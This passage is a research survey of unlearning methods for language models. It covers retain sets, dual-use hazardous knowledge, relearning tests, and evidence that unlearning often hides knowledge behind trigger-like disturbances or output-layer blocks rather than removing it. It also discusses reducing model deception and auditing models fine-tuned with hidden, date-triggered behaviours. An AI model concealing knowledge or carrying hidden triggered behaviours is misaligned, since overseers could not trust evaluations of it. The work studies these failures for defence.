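Comparisons between unlearning and DPO are inconclusive. DPO had almost no effect on sycophancy in Ling and colleagues' tests, but in Tang and Khanna's it cut deception in R1 from 50.4% to 2.5%, as much as PACT did. It also lowered R1's general knowledge score by 5.7 points, compared with 0.3 for PACT. The two studies used different models and training data, so the choice of training examples may matter as much as the choice between unlearning and alignment.

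Researchers who call their work unlearning also tend to aim to remove the behaviour from the model's weights, not just make it rare in the replies. Tang and Khanna tested PACT against that goal and found that ten further training steps on deceptive examples brought back most of the deception.

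## Sparing what lies close to the target

Tang and Khanna's distilled models stopped deceiving users but also began to ignore their system prompts. Following system prompts is an ability close to the behaviour the researchers wanted to remove, and this kind of damage is hard to avoid when it is unclear exactly what the target includes.

### Where a larger target ends

When the target is a single fact, it is fairly clear what falls outside it. An edit to the city of the Space Needle should leave the tower's height alone, though edits sometimes disturb such facts by accident. Target and non-target knowledge are harder to separate in a field like virology. How a virus enters a cell matters both to someone designing a vaccine and to someone trying to make the virus more infectious, so a developer has to decide which questions about it the model should still answer.

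Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, describe an imbalance between forgetting and retention. Forgetting has to spread from a few training questions to every way of asking about the same facts, while retention has to cover everything else the model knows, which nobody can list. In practice, the retain set therefore determines where the target ends. If a forget set covers the 1986 explosion of the space shuttle Challenger and the retain set contains only general encyclopedia text, nothing in the training data separates the disaster from the shuttle's earlier flights, and a method can lower its loss by damaging the model's knowledge of both.

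A single document can contain both facts the model should forget and facts it should keep. *DUSK* (2026) uses such documents, in which the facts to forget appear only in the forget set and the facts to keep also appear in other documents. Nine recent methods often removed the wording of the target documents, but they either erased shared facts as well or failed to forget the unique ones fully.

### Distant and close retain sets

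RMU uses Wikipedia articles, which are distant from the target, as its retain set because a closer set led the model to relearn the target. A distant set protects fluency and general knowledge, but most of the damage may be to knowledge close to the target.

*Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) proves for the simple case of linear regression that gradient ascent does the most damage to examples aligned with the forgotten one, much as Kim and colleagues' gradient estimate would suggest. A retain set of unrelated examples would therefore neither prevent nor reveal that damage.

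Knowledge can be close to the target in several ways. Chang and Lee (2025), in *Which Retain Set Matters for LLM Unlearning?*, compared three kinds of neighbour for targets such as J. K. Rowling.

| Kind of neighbour | Example |
|---|---|
| Same profession | On which river did Mark Twain pilot a steamboat? |
| Associated person | What was Emma Watson's first lead role? |
| Same form of question | When was Nelson Mandela born? |

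To find questions of the same form, they replaced names with placeholders and computed

similarity = 1 − (number of single-character edits) / (length of the longer question)

"When was [PERSON] born?" and "Where was [PERSON] born?" differ by two edits, and the longer one has 24 characters, so their similarity is about 0.92. The questions about Rowling's and Mandela's births become identical and score 1.

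Chang and Lee tested this on ten well-known people and on the invented authors in TOFU. Questions of the same form as those being forgotten lost the most accuracy, and they lost more when they also concerned a related person or profession. A retain set made of such questions protected that form best, and it protected other kinds of questions at least as well as the usual retain sets did. A model trained to forget the answer to "When was Rowling born?" may partly be learning to fail at questions about birth dates. The forget sets were questions and answers, so form may matter less when the forget set consists of research papers.

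Retain sets close to the target take work to build. The dataset in *Opt-Out* (2024) covers 20 real-world targets and uses 144 neighbouring entities, with 90,954 retain examples to 15,651 forget examples, or almost six to one. *CURaTE* (2026) treats this work as too slow for developers facing urgent requests, and proposes a method that needs no retain set. The examples most exposed to damage can also be the hardest to find. *On Large Language Model Continual Unlearning* (2024) cites private information and planted triggers that affect only rare behaviour as cases of this.

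General text is easier to cut back on than neighbouring examples. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* combines the two, using Wikipedia as the general text. In a test on TOFU, moderate cuts to the Wikipedia text barely affected retained knowledge, which suffered only when very little was left. A developer who has to limit the amount of training text should probably give priority to the neighbours. *Machine Unlearning Under Retain–Forget Entanglement* proposes a two-phase method for using them without immediately undoing the forgetting. The first phase raises the loss on the forget set while protecting only less related samples, and the second limits the damage to closely related ones.

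How much a retain set can protect also depends on how the model organises its knowledge. Wybitul (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, trained six small models on English Wikipedia, separating biology from other knowledge inside each model to varying degrees. For the same amount of forgetting, the most separated models lost about a quarter as much of the knowledge they were meant to keep under two unlearning methods, and about three quarters as much under a third. The data and the unlearning methods were the same throughout, so this is direct evidence that entanglement causes some of the damage. But a developer has to create the separation during training, before any request to unlearn.

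### Forgetting too little and too much

Peleg and colleagues call the two possible errors under-forgetting, when the model still produces the target knowledge in response to another question, and over-forgetting, when it loses other knowledge as well. Their training and test dataset, SUITE, covers four topics: the Challenger disaster, the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's medical history and Britney Spears's conservatorship.

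Each topic has 25 facts, and each fact is tested with three kinds of question. For example, a direct question is how many seconds after liftoff Challenger broke apart, and a reverse question is which shuttle broke apart after 73 seconds. An indirect question is how far into the flight the disaster of January 1986 happened, without naming the shuttle. Every question has 15 wordings, and a fact counts as forgotten only if none of them gets the model to reveal it.

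The retain questions range across 16 levels, from the nearest facts, such as the year of Challenger's first flight, to other missions and accidents. Some share only the form of a target question, such as how many seconds Usain Bolt took to run 100 metres. Others share only a word, such as the depth of the Challenger Deep, part of an ocean trench.

The researchers first trained Llama 3.2 3B on narrower data, with only direct questions about the disaster and retain questions on related topics. After RMU, the model revealed 4% of the facts when asked directly, 80% once indirect questions were included, and all of them once reverse questions were included too. It also lost knowledge it was meant to keep, answering none of the nearest retain questions, down from 44% before.

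They then repeated the training with SUITE's own data, which includes reverse questions and retain questions of every type, but no indirect questions. JensUn++ is their own method.

| Method | Facts still known, narrow data | Facts still known, SUITE data | Retain score, narrow data | Retain score, SUITE data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 51.1% | 51.1% |
| Gradient difference | 16% | 4% | 23.8% | 45.2% |
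| Negative preference optimisation | 96% | 12% | 40.8% | 39.8% |
| RMU | 100% | 100% | 46.9% | 49.8% |
| JensUn++ | 4% | 0% | 47.1% | 50.5% |

For gradient difference, better data nearly doubled the retain score and reduced leaks. Peleg and colleagues conclude that data matters at least as much as the choice of method. RMU is the exception, but they tuned only its learning rate and loss weights, and it is sensitive to other settings.

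The measure of forgetting is strict because it counts a fact as known if any of the 45 wordings brings it out. If each wording had an independent 5% chance of doing so, the fact would count as known about 90% of the time. That standard is sensible for a secret, since a user can keep asking, but a score of 100% may overstate how often the facts would come out in ordinary use. The retain score, by contrast, is an average, so it can hide a complete loss at one level.

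Single words can also trigger over-forgetting. Peleg and colleagues asked the RMU model trained on the narrow data which letter in "Challenger" is the first to appear twice. It answered with a string of repeated words. The model reacted to every capitalised "Challenger" but not to the lowercase word.

JensUn++ trains the model to respond to target questions with a refusal, such as "I am unable to verify this information", and to switch to the refusal even after starting the original answer. For retained questions, it penalises any change from the original model's predictions. Each training step also pairs target and retained questions of the same type, so that the model can't learn to refuse based on a question's form.

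When the researchers removed all four topics in sequence from Llama 3.2 3B, the share of known facts fell from 95% to 3%, while the retain score fell only from 53.2% to 51.6%. It fell most on the questions closest to the removed topics, from 44.0% to 38.7%. An earlier version of the method left 14% of the facts and lowered the score on those closest questions to 25.3%. However, each topic had only 25 facts, far fewer than a whole science contains.

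### Harmless questions that mention the target

A prompt can mention a dangerous subject and still ask something harmless. In an example from *RA²* (Ling, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), a model treated with RMU answered "chlorophyll" when asked which pigment makes plants green, but produced "This is a saaaa" when the same question followed a preface about biosafety review.

They measured the effect by adding hazard-related material within or before MMLU questions, without changing the correct answers. RMU-LAT is a version of RMU with adversarial training, and RA² is their own method. The last two columns show results when a WMDP example or a short harmful-sounding cue comes before the question.

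| Method | Ordinary MMLU | Hazard-related text inserted | WMDP example first | Harmful biology cue first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 56.4% | 51.5% | 29.4% | 50.0% |
| RMU-LAT | 57.5% | 46.5% | 24.6% | 42.2% |
| RA² | 56.6% | 55.7% | 43.0% | 56.2% |

Guessing gives 25%, so the RMU model could hardly answer ordinary questions after a WMDP example. This fits RMU's design, which pushes hidden states for dangerous text towards a random point that later layers were never trained to use.

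RA² chooses a more useful destination. It collects a set of anchors, hidden states that summarise the retain set, and pulls each state from the forget set towards the few anchors nearest to it. If *d*_j is the cosine distance (one minus the cosine) to anchor *j*, the loss for one state is

Σⱼ αⱼ dⱼ, where αⱼ = exp(−dⱼ/τ) / Σᵢ exp(−dᵢ/τ)

The setting τ controls how strongly the nearest anchor dominates. If two anchors are at distances 0.1 and 0.3 and τ is 0.2, their weights are about 0.73 and 0.27, and the loss is about 0.15. The state leaves its old position but stays in a region that the later layers can interpret. The method reduces the problem but doesn't solve it, since it still loses 13.6 points after a WMDP example.

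### Hazardous abilities from harmless knowledge

Improving the retain set assumes that harmful knowledge can in principle be separated from the rest. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, doubt this. They argue that a fact can go into a forget set, but an ability combines many pieces of knowledge, sometimes from different fields, and each piece may be harmless. A model that has unlearned a particular software exploit might rebuild it from basic programming concepts. To prevent this, the forget set would have to include those concepts too.

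Barez and colleagues also argue that the same knowledge can serve safety. Details of a software vulnerability help attackers, but defenders need them to fix it. Without such knowledge, a model might also fail to recognise or avoid similar flaws in new contexts. They therefore see unlearning as one part of a safety strategy, better suited to deleting identifiable data than to controlling abilities. For dual-use knowledge, they suggest making access depend on context.

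Results on WMDP count against the strongest version of this argument, that hazardous and general knowledge are inseparable. RMU removed most of Zephyr-7B's measured biosecurity knowledge but lowered its MMLU score by only one point. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* reports lowering Yi-34B's biosecurity accuracy from 75.3% to 45.2%, while MMLU fell only from 72.6% to 71.0%.

However, these results don't show that unlearning does little damage to nearby knowledge. MMLU covers 57 subjects, so if all counted equally, losing 30 points in virology would lower the average by only about half a point. WMDP tests separate pieces of knowledge, and a model that fails it might still work out a missing step from what it still knows. SUITE's indirect questions don't test this either, because they don't require the model to rebuild a deleted fact from harmless ones.

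Barez and colleagues offer examples but no experiment. How much a model can rebuild depends on how well it reasons and on what was removed. It may be able to reconstruct a simple exploit from general principles, but not a laboratory detail that scientists found by trial and error. A direct test would remove the hazardous details, leave the harmless background, and measure whether the model can still plan the whole task. Until someone runs such a test, a low WMDP score is evidence that a model has lost access to certain knowledge, but much weaker evidence that it has lost the ability to cause harm.

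### Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning

Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, tries to draw the edge with pairs of requests from the same field, one hazardous and one harmless. Checking that a patch fixes a vulnerability, for example, is close to exploiting the vulnerability. The method works as follows:

1. The model reads the harmless requests from 2,076 pairs, and the developer records the vector *h* that enters a chosen weight matrix *W* at each token.
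2. The developer averages *hh*ᵀ over all tokens. The eigenvectors of the resulting matrix are directions, and each eigenvalue measures how much of the harmless activity lies along its direction.
3. The developer keeps the fewest directions that together account for 95% of that activity, as the columns of a matrix *V*.
4. The matrix *P* = *I* − *VV*ᵀ, where *I* is the identity, deletes those directions from any vector.
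5. Every update Δ*W* acts through *P*, so the new weights are *W* + Δ*W* *P*.

If *h* lies entirely within the protected directions, *Ph* is zero and the update can't change the layer's output for *h*. Suppose there are two dimensions and harmless requests all lie along (1, 0). *P* then has rows (0, 0) and (0, 1). A hazardous request at (0.8, 0.6) becomes (0, 0.6), so the update can act on the part that distinguishes it from harmless ones. A hazardous request at (0.99, 0.14) becomes (0, 0.14), so the update has only a small component to act on.

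Ronchetti protects directions much as AlphaEdit and KUDA do, but takes them from the harmless requests nearest the hazard. With 100 requests, these directions took up on average only 8% of the dimensions in the last quarter of the layers, where the method makes its changes. Elsewhere in the network, the protected share grew from 4.0% with 10 requests to 26.6% with 500, so protecting more harmless requests leaves fewer dimensions for unlearning.

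The main version trains a small add-on to the weights by gradient ascent on 800 passages about cybersecurity. The table shows results before and after this training.

| Model | Hazardous requests answered | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 22.5% → 3.9% | 49.3% → 48.0% | 73.9% → 72.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 30.6% → 23.3% | 41.1% → 40.6% | 57.1% → 56.3% |
| SmolLM3 3B | 98.8% → 99.6% | 42.7% → 42.1% | 58.0% → 58.2% |
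| Granite 4.2 3B | 78.0% → 66.9% | 38.4% → 28.1% | 52.4% → 32.3% |

Qwen refused far more hazardous requests but kept nearly all the knowledge that WMDP measures. SmolLM, which almost never refused to begin with, didn't improve. Ronchetti concludes that the method mainly strengthens refusals a model already tends to give. Only Granite lost much of its hazardous knowledge, and it lost general knowledge too. A second version, which computes the change in one step, has the same trade-off. When it protected only 90% of the harmless activity, Gemma's WMDP score fell to 35.0% and its MMLU score to 49.6%.

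All four models answered at least 99.6% of the harmless requests after training, but this score measures only compliance, not whether the answers were right. Training Qwen without the projection, as a control, also left its compliance with harmless requests unchanged, so the score isn't evidence that the projection protected anything. When zero to four harmless examples preceded each hazardous request, the control complied with 1.25% of the hazardous requests on average, compared with 9.97% for the projected version. Ronchetti attributes the control's lower rate to damage to the model's understanding of the harmless examples. That is plausible, but grading the answers to harmless requests would be a better test.

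The projected version also resisted 100 steps of further training on hazardous text, but it had lowered Qwen's WMDP score by only about one point, so the model had little to regain. Ronchetti did not compare the method with RMU or negative preference optimisation.

### Recognising what the model should not do

Unlearning a behaviour may also create blind spots like those that Barez and colleagues describe. A model that never writes abuse may still need to recognise it to moderate a forum or advise someone who has received a threatening message. Barez and colleagues warn that removing a model's ability to generate harmful content could impair its understanding of context in related, harmless areas, but they don't measure this.

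The risk probably depends on how a method identifies the behaviour. A loss on abusive replies makes the model less likely to write them and may leave its ability to recognise abuse mostly intact. When DPO made GPT-2 less toxic, the components that promote insults stayed in its weights. A method that changes the hidden states of toxic text is riskier, because a moderator's prompt also contains toxic text. Atil and colleagues' method removes the component that a probe uses to tell toxic text from harmless text, so that probe no longer works, though the model may have other ways to recognise an insult.

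Toxicity rates and MMLU scores would not reveal such a loss. A developer could check for it simply by having the model label abusive and civil comments before and after unlearning, including comments that quote abuse to criticise it. Half of those comments, with their correct labels, could also go into the retain set. They are the behavioural equivalent of SUITE's nearest questions, since they contain the same words as the forget set but call for a response the developer wants to keep.

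## Whether the target is removed or only hidden

Unlearning can damage knowledge that a developer wanted to keep. It can also leave the target in place even when test scores make it appear to be gone. To check, researchers question the model in other ways, train it a little more, examine its weights, or compare it with models that never learned the subject.

### What each test can establish

A good result supports a different conclusion for each size of target.

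| Target | Usual test | What a good result shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training records | Comparison with a retrained model | The two models behave alike on the measures used | Whether they would respond alike to further training |
| One fact | A question about it | That wording no longer brings out the fact | Other wordings, the reverse question, facts that imply it |
| A body of knowledge | Many questions across the subject | The model can't use the knowledge in that format | Other formats, and whether a little training restores it |
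| A behaviour | The rate of bad outputs on a set of prompts | The behaviour is rarer on prompts like those | Other kinds of prompt, and triggers nobody tried |

The format of a test can by itself produce a low score. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (2025) scored unlearned models on WMDP's biosecurity questions in two ways, from the answer the model wrote and from the scores it gave to the possible answers. A written answer in the wrong format counted as a guess, worth 25%. A model that knows enough to get 70% of the questions right but writes gibberish in reply to half of them would therefore get a written score of 47.5%, although it has forgotten nothing. The study found that answer format explained the low accuracy of some unlearned models. Li and colleagues avoided this problem in their tests of RMU by comparing the model's scores for the four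 answer letters.

The wording of a question matters too. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, measured how much each word in a question contributes to the answer by removing the word and recording how far the answer's log probability fell. If it fell from −0.1 to −2.1 without "Scotland", that word contributed 2.0. They did this before and after unlearning, using six methods on three models.

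On questions about BBC news articles, models still relied on roughly the same words in 69.6% of the cases where they kept the right answer, but in only 35.4% of the cases where they lost it. Adding an instruction to focus on the original keywords then recovered an average of 51% of the lost answers about the news and 31% of those about Harry Potter, without changing the weights. The researchers tried several sets of keywords for each question, which made lucky guesses more likely. Even so, the models could still produce many of the answers they seemed to have forgotten.

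### MUSE and its retrained reference

Unlike most tests, MUSE, the benchmark that uses the Harry Potter novels and BBC news, supplies a model trained in the same way but without the forget set. Under the benchmark's six criteria, the unlearned model should no longer recite the forgotten text, answer questions about it or reveal that it was in the training data. It should also keep its other knowledge, and the method should cope with larger forget sets and with several unlearning requests in a row.

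Yoon and colleagues point out that MUSE compares the unlearned model directly with the retrained model only in the privacy test. In the tests of reciting text and answering questions, a lower score counts as better, even if it is below the retrained model's.

The privacy test uses a membership inference attack, which often relies on low loss as a sign that a passage was in the training data. The attack's AUC is the probability that it ranks a random passage from the forget set as likelier training text than a random passage that neither model trained on. For the retrained model this should be near 0.5, since both passages are new to it. An AUC of 0.9 after unlearning would mean that the forgotten passages still stand out as training text. An AUC of 0.1 would also be a failure, because gradient ascent can push the loss on those passages so far above the loss on unseen text that an attacker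 could recognise them by it.

Yoon and colleagues treat RWKU and WMDP, which have no retrained reference model, as tests of suppression, however hard the questions are. They also note that some later studies use TOFU's questions without its retrained reference model.

### Relearning tests

In a relearning test, researchers briefly train an unlearned model and check whether the lost knowledge comes back. If they train it on virology papers and its virology score rises, the model may have recovered the old knowledge or learned it afresh from the papers. Feng, Xu and colleagues argue in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive* that some evaluations add substantial new information to the model, which can hide how well the unlearning worked.

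In *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, Deeb and Roger (2024) divide the target facts into two groups, chosen so that nobody could infer a fact in one group from those in the other. After unlearning both groups, they retrain the model on one and test it on the other.

One dataset pairs random names with random years of birth. Learning that one invented person was born in 1952 doesn't help a model work out when another was born, so if it starts giving the second person's year correctly, the information must already have been in its weights.

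Deeb and Roger tested gradient difference, RMU and a method that trains the model on wrong answers. For facts the models had learned in pretraining, accuracy on the second group returned to 88% of its level before unlearning. A model that originally answered 80% of four-option questions correctly would return to about 70%, while a model without the facts would stay near 25%.

This result makes sense if unlearning made one broad change that blocked all the facts, since undoing the change for some would then undo it for the rest. RMU could work this way, because it moves the hidden states for every dangerous text towards the same point. The result would be hard to explain if unlearning had erased the facts one by one.

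*Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, a LessWrong post about work by Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), offers a general explanation for why unlearning can hide an ability without removing it. Training spreads an ability across the weights in whatever way helped prediction, and most unlearning methods change those weights very little. The outputs change, but most of what produced the ability remains in the weights.

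Small changes to a model's weights can be undone unintentionally. Yoon and colleagues cite evidence that quantisation, which stores weights at lower precision so that a model runs on cheaper hardware, can bring back forgotten information. For example, if unlearning moves a weight from 0.52 to 0.54, rounding to one decimal place gives 0.5 in both cases, which erases the change.

Deeb and Roger also warn that tests on facts added by fine-tuning may make unlearning look more robust than it is on facts from pretraining. This concern applies to TOFU and other benchmarks built on invented people. Recovering the facts with their method is stronger evidence than failing to recover them, because longer or better-chosen training might have succeeded.

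### Two ways of hiding hazardous knowledge

Relearning tests change the model, so they show only indirectly how it hid the answers. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked inside the unlearned models. They worked through a fellowship programme at Anthropic and used publicly released models from which other researchers had tried to remove the knowledge covered by WMDP's cybersecurity subject. They conclude that most of the methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it. A Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘* (2026), gives the detailed figures.

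Shone and Dunlap tested models on the usual choice among letters and also compared the probabilities each model gave to the text of each answer. Fourteen of the 23 models still gave the right text the highest probability on most of the questions that the original model had answered correctly. Some models scored close to 25% on the letters, which on its own would suggest that unlearning had completely succeeded.

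They found two main ways in which the models hid answers:

- **A trigger.** Text about cybersecurity sets off a disturbance in the model's hidden states, which spoils the later computation. Shone and Dunlap compare this to a backdoor, like the triggers that attackers plant in training data. The methods that looked most successful on the letter test worked this way.
- **A block near the output.** The right answer seems to take shape partway through the layers, and the last layers then push it down. Gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and a method called TAR worked this way. They strengthened neurons that are active on all kinds of text, usually by 3 to 50 times, and by hundreds of times with TAR.

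A model can sometimes rank the right answer first by using general knowledge of computing, so the ranking alone doesn't prove that it has the specific knowledge. The study's interventions are stronger evidence. In some of the models, resetting a few dozen of the roughly 460,000 neurons to their earlier state moved some suppressed answers back to first place.

The few dozen neurons in the unlearned models seem more likely to control whether the models give the answers than to store them. In the companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Shone and Dunlap found that it usually takes changes to many neurons to make a model get even one fact wrong. For 15 of 18 facts, it took changes to between 44 and 273 neurons, according to 凤凰网.

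In the models outside the group of 14, the knowledge may also be hidden rather than removed. With two methods, K-FADE and CUT, the right answer came first only 32% to 47% of the time, low enough that the knowledge could seem to have been removed. But unlearning had shifted the hidden states for cybersecurity questions in a common direction. When Shone and Dunlap removed that one direction, the right answer came first 72% to 84% of the time.

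*Erase or Hide?* also reports that widely used methods leave the target knowledge in place and create neurons that suppress it. A trigger would also explain the failures Ling and colleagues observed when a hazardous-looking preface came before an ordinary question.

### High scores and high leakage

WMDP's questions test real knowledge, so researchers can't be sure exactly what a model knew or where it learned it. Microsoft Research's *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026) reports a more controlled study, done with UMass researchers, that used facts about invented authors.

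The unlearned models scored high for forget quality on standard tests, but they still leaked much of the information when researchers changed the questions and used strategic prompts. eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026) reports that the information was recovered in up to 84.3% of tests. Although this is the maximum, a method with good scores should not have allowed it in any setting.

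Both results can be right because forget quality compares the unlearned and retrained models only on a fixed set of answers, and the models could still differ on every other kind of prompt. A developer could also ask the retrained model the new questions. If the retrained model never produces the facts but the unlearned model often does, the match in forget quality was superficial.

The models in this study learned the facts by fine-tuning, the setting in which Deeb and Roger expect unlearning to look more robust than it is. The high leakage therefore probably doesn't mean that invented authors are an unusually hard target. The facts also leaked without any change to the weights, so keeping a model's weights private doesn't guarantee that hidden facts will stay hidden.

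### Whether methods change the right weights

Unlearning that removes knowledge should change the weights that hold it, but nobody knows which weights those are in an ordinary model. A researcher could locate them with an existing tool, but would then be testing only whether the unlearning method changes the weights the tool identified. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *LACUNA* by choosing which weights will hold the knowledge before the model learns it.

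Researchers took two OLMo models, with about one billion and seven billion weights, and continued their pretraining on ordinary text mixed with text about 1,200 invented people. They divided the people into six groups and gave each group its own random 5% of the eligible weights. Text about a person could change only the weights given to that person's group, while ordinary text could change all the weights.

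In a model with four weights, for example, a passage about one person might produce the gradient (0.4, −0.2, 0.1, 0.3). If that person's group is assigned only the second weight, the researchers set the other three gradient values to zero. With a learning rate of 0.1, the second weight rises by 0.02 and the others stay the same. Models trained this way still learned many of the personal details, and their general abilities hardly changed.

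Three groups supplied the forget set and the other three the retain set. Boglioni and colleagues then measured whether unlearning changed the forget groups' weights more than other weights. They again used an AUC, here the probability that a randomly chosen weight from the forget groups has a higher change score than one from outside them. The AUC is 1 if targeting is perfect and 0.5 if the changes are indiscriminate.

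On email addresses in the smaller model, SimNPO scored 0.515. The other two methods, AlphaEdit and MemFlex, which uses gradients to choose the parts of the model to change, scored no higher. The researchers measured change in several ways, including its size and whether it reversed the changes made when the model learned the facts, and reported each method's best result. An unfavourable measure is therefore unlikely to explain the low scores.

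For comparison, an "oracle" version of plain gradient difference was allowed to change only the weights where the target was located. It scored 0.915, as expected given that restriction. SimNPO suppressed the email addresses almost as well, so a test of the models' answers could hardly have distinguished the oracle, which changed the right weights, from SimNPO, which changed weights almost at random.

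The difference appeared when Boglioni and colleagues fine-tuned each unlearned model on memorised details of other people, who were in neither the forget set nor the retain set. They counted for how many of the 100 forgotten people each model leaked details at least once in 200 attempts. The models unlearned with AlphaEdit and MemFlex leaked a large share of the email addresses, the SimNPO model leaked fewer, and the oracle leaked the fewest.

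Email addresses are fairly predictable, so some of these leaks may have been guesses, but guessing doesn't explain why some methods leaked more than others. For phone numbers and driver's licences, SimNPO resisted the test as well as the oracle did. Precise targeting seems to help, but methods without it can sometimes make a detail hard to recover.

LACUNA's models also store knowledge in a definite location, which Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge ordinary models may not do. The companion study by Shone and Dunlap suggests that even one fact usually involves many neurons. LACUNA therefore doesn't show how much of an ordinary model a developer would have to change, but it does show that current methods miss the right weights even when such weights exist. This adds to Hase and colleagues' finding that edits work equally well in layers where tracing does not locate the fact.

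### Models that never learned the subject

A relearning test is easier to interpret if the unlearned model is compared with one that never had the knowledge. Suppose an unlearned model regains its virology score after 100 steps of training, while a model that never saw virology needs 1,000 to reach the same score. The unlearned model must have kept something. If both needed 1,000 steps, the result would be consistent with removal.

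EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* (2025) filtered text related to biological threats out of the pretraining data. The resulting models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such text, more than ten times as long as models protected by existing post-training methods. Filtering caused no measured loss of unrelated abilities.

The filtered models could still use dangerous information if it appeared in the prompt, for instance in results from a search tool. RMU may do better on this point because it also disrupts how the model processes dangerous text in a prompt. A developer worried about both stored knowledge and search results might therefore combine filtering with some form of suppression.

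Filtering has to happen before training, so it can't be used to meet a request that arrives later. It also doesn't guarantee lasting protection. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026), published by the UK's AI Security Institute, studies models that learn from sequences of amino acids as language models learn from text. The researchers trained ESM-2 models, with between 8 million and 3 billion weights, on data without viral proteins.

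On viral proteins, the filtered models were worse at filling in missing amino acids, predicting the effects of mutations and predicting which distant parts of a protein touch. Their performance on other proteins stayed largely the same. The damage was concentrated in proteins from viruses that infect humans, and it grew with the size of the model. Fine-tuning on sequences from the removed virus families restored the lost performance, which took about $80 of computing time for the largest models.

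The fine-tuning taught the models about viral families that the filter had kept out of their training data, so it did not recover hidden knowledge. The result does show a limit on what unlearning could achieve. Even if a method perfectly removed knowledge of viral proteins from such a model, someone who had the sequences and the skill to use them could put it back for about $80.

The cost of training a model on a subject it has no knowledge of evidently varies a great deal with the model's size, how much material the subject requires and whether that material is easy to get. The AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) still calls stringent filtering one of the most promising safeguards for models with public weights, since undoing it often takes much more computing than undoing protections added after training. But developers have sometimes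 cited filtering to justify releasing weights openly, and the $80 figure weakens that argument considerably for small scientific models.

### Weights that a developer can take out

Filtering also requires labelling billions of documents, and some labels will be wrong. *Selective Gradient Masking* describes an alternative that tolerates more labelling mistakes. During pretraining, text with the target label can update only a reserved set of weights, which the developer deletes afterwards. LACUNA used nearly the same technique to plant facts in known places in the model.

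In a test on a model trained on Wikipedia, one technique removed knowledge of biology, and restoring it took seven times as much retraining as it did after a conventional unlearning method. When some labels were wrong, the technique also gave a better trade-off between removing the target and keeping everything else than filtering did.

Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes a related approach that AE Studio developed with the company. The method gives each dual-use subject its own removable module. A developer could keep the virology module for vaccine researchers and remove it for everyone else, which neither filtering nor ordinary unlearning allows with a single model. The work is preliminary, and Anthropic does not use it in its production models.

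Both techniques require the developer to choose the subjects before training. That is feasible for virology, which developers already know they may want to remove. The techniques wouldn't help if a rights holder complained about a particular novel two years after the model's release.

### Distillation after unlearning

Lee, Foote and colleagues looked for a way to remove a target from an existing model. They began with an idealised form of unlearning, training a model to imitate the outputs of another model that had never learned the target. Even then, a few steps of further training restored the lost ability. This is a serious problem for any standard based only on outputs, including most of MUSE's measures, because a model can behave almost exactly like the retraining reference and still contain the target.

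Their solution is distillation, which trains a new model, the student, on the outputs of an existing one, the teacher. The developer first suppresses the target in the teacher by ordinary unlearning. The student starts from random weights and learns from outputs that no longer show the target, so it has no earlier knowledge that could remain hidden. In their experiments, the student learned the teacher's behaviour but not the ability that unlearning had only suppressed in the teacher.

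Training a student from scratch takes a lot of computing, so Lee, Foote and colleagues also tried a method that needs less. They partly randomised the weights of a copy of the unlearned model, then trained the copy to imitate the original unlearned model. More randomisation destroys more of the hidden ability but requires more training to repair the rest. At the strongest setting, on small language and arithmetic tasks, the result was as robust as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data and took 60% to 80% of the computing that retraining did.

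If the same proportion held for Llama 2 7B, distillation would take roughly 110,000 to 147,000 GPU-hours, compared with one hour for Eldan and Russinovich's method. A developer could not use that much computing time on every request, but might do so once before releasing a model. Distillation also makes suppression useful, because the student needs outputs that no longer show the target. However, the student can still learn anything that the teacher's outputs reveal.

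### Evidence on behaviours

Researchers have done much less of this kind of testing on behaviours, partly because Deeb and Roger's design doesn't suit them. It depends on facts that can't be inferred from one another, whereas a behaviour is a tendency that generalises across cases. If a model made civil by unlearning is trained on 20 insults about cooking and starts insulting people about football, it may have kept its old tendency or learned a new one. Ilharco and colleagues made GPT-2 far more toxic by fine-tuning it on toxic comments, with no unlearning beforehand.

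A fair comparison would use a model that never had the behaviour and received the same training. Such a model is hard to find for abuse, because almost any large collection of web text contains plenty of it.

This makes it hard to interpret the reversals that Tang and Khanna, and Sondej and colleagues, saw after further training. The reversals suggest that the behaviours were still there, but they don't show how quickly a model without the behaviour would have learned it.

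GPT-2's weights provide more direct evidence. Lee, Bai and colleagues reversed the effect of DPO without showing the model any new toxic text, so it can't have relearned the behaviour from examples. Their study covered one small model and an alignment method, but NPO, which derives from DPO, could well leave similar components behind.

Behaviours that researchers plant themselves are easier to study because the model as it was before can serve as the reference. Shone and Dunlap used 68 fine-tuned models, 58 with a hidden behaviour and 10 without. An AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, tried to work out what fine-tuning had taught each one. It identified the hidden behaviour 40% of the time when it saw only the models' outputs. According to 凤凰网, this rose to 61% when it could also push a model's internal states in the direction that fine-tuning had changed most, and to 75% when it could also see which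 neurons had changed.

One of the models talked about Israeli food only when a prompt was set in 2027. None of the audit's prompts mentioned that year, so the behaviour never appeared in the outputs, but the auditor with the neuron readings identified it in all three attempts. None of these models had been through unlearning. Still, if a developer had tried to unlearn that behaviour and then measured its rate on the same prompts, the rate would have been zero whether or not the unlearning had worked.

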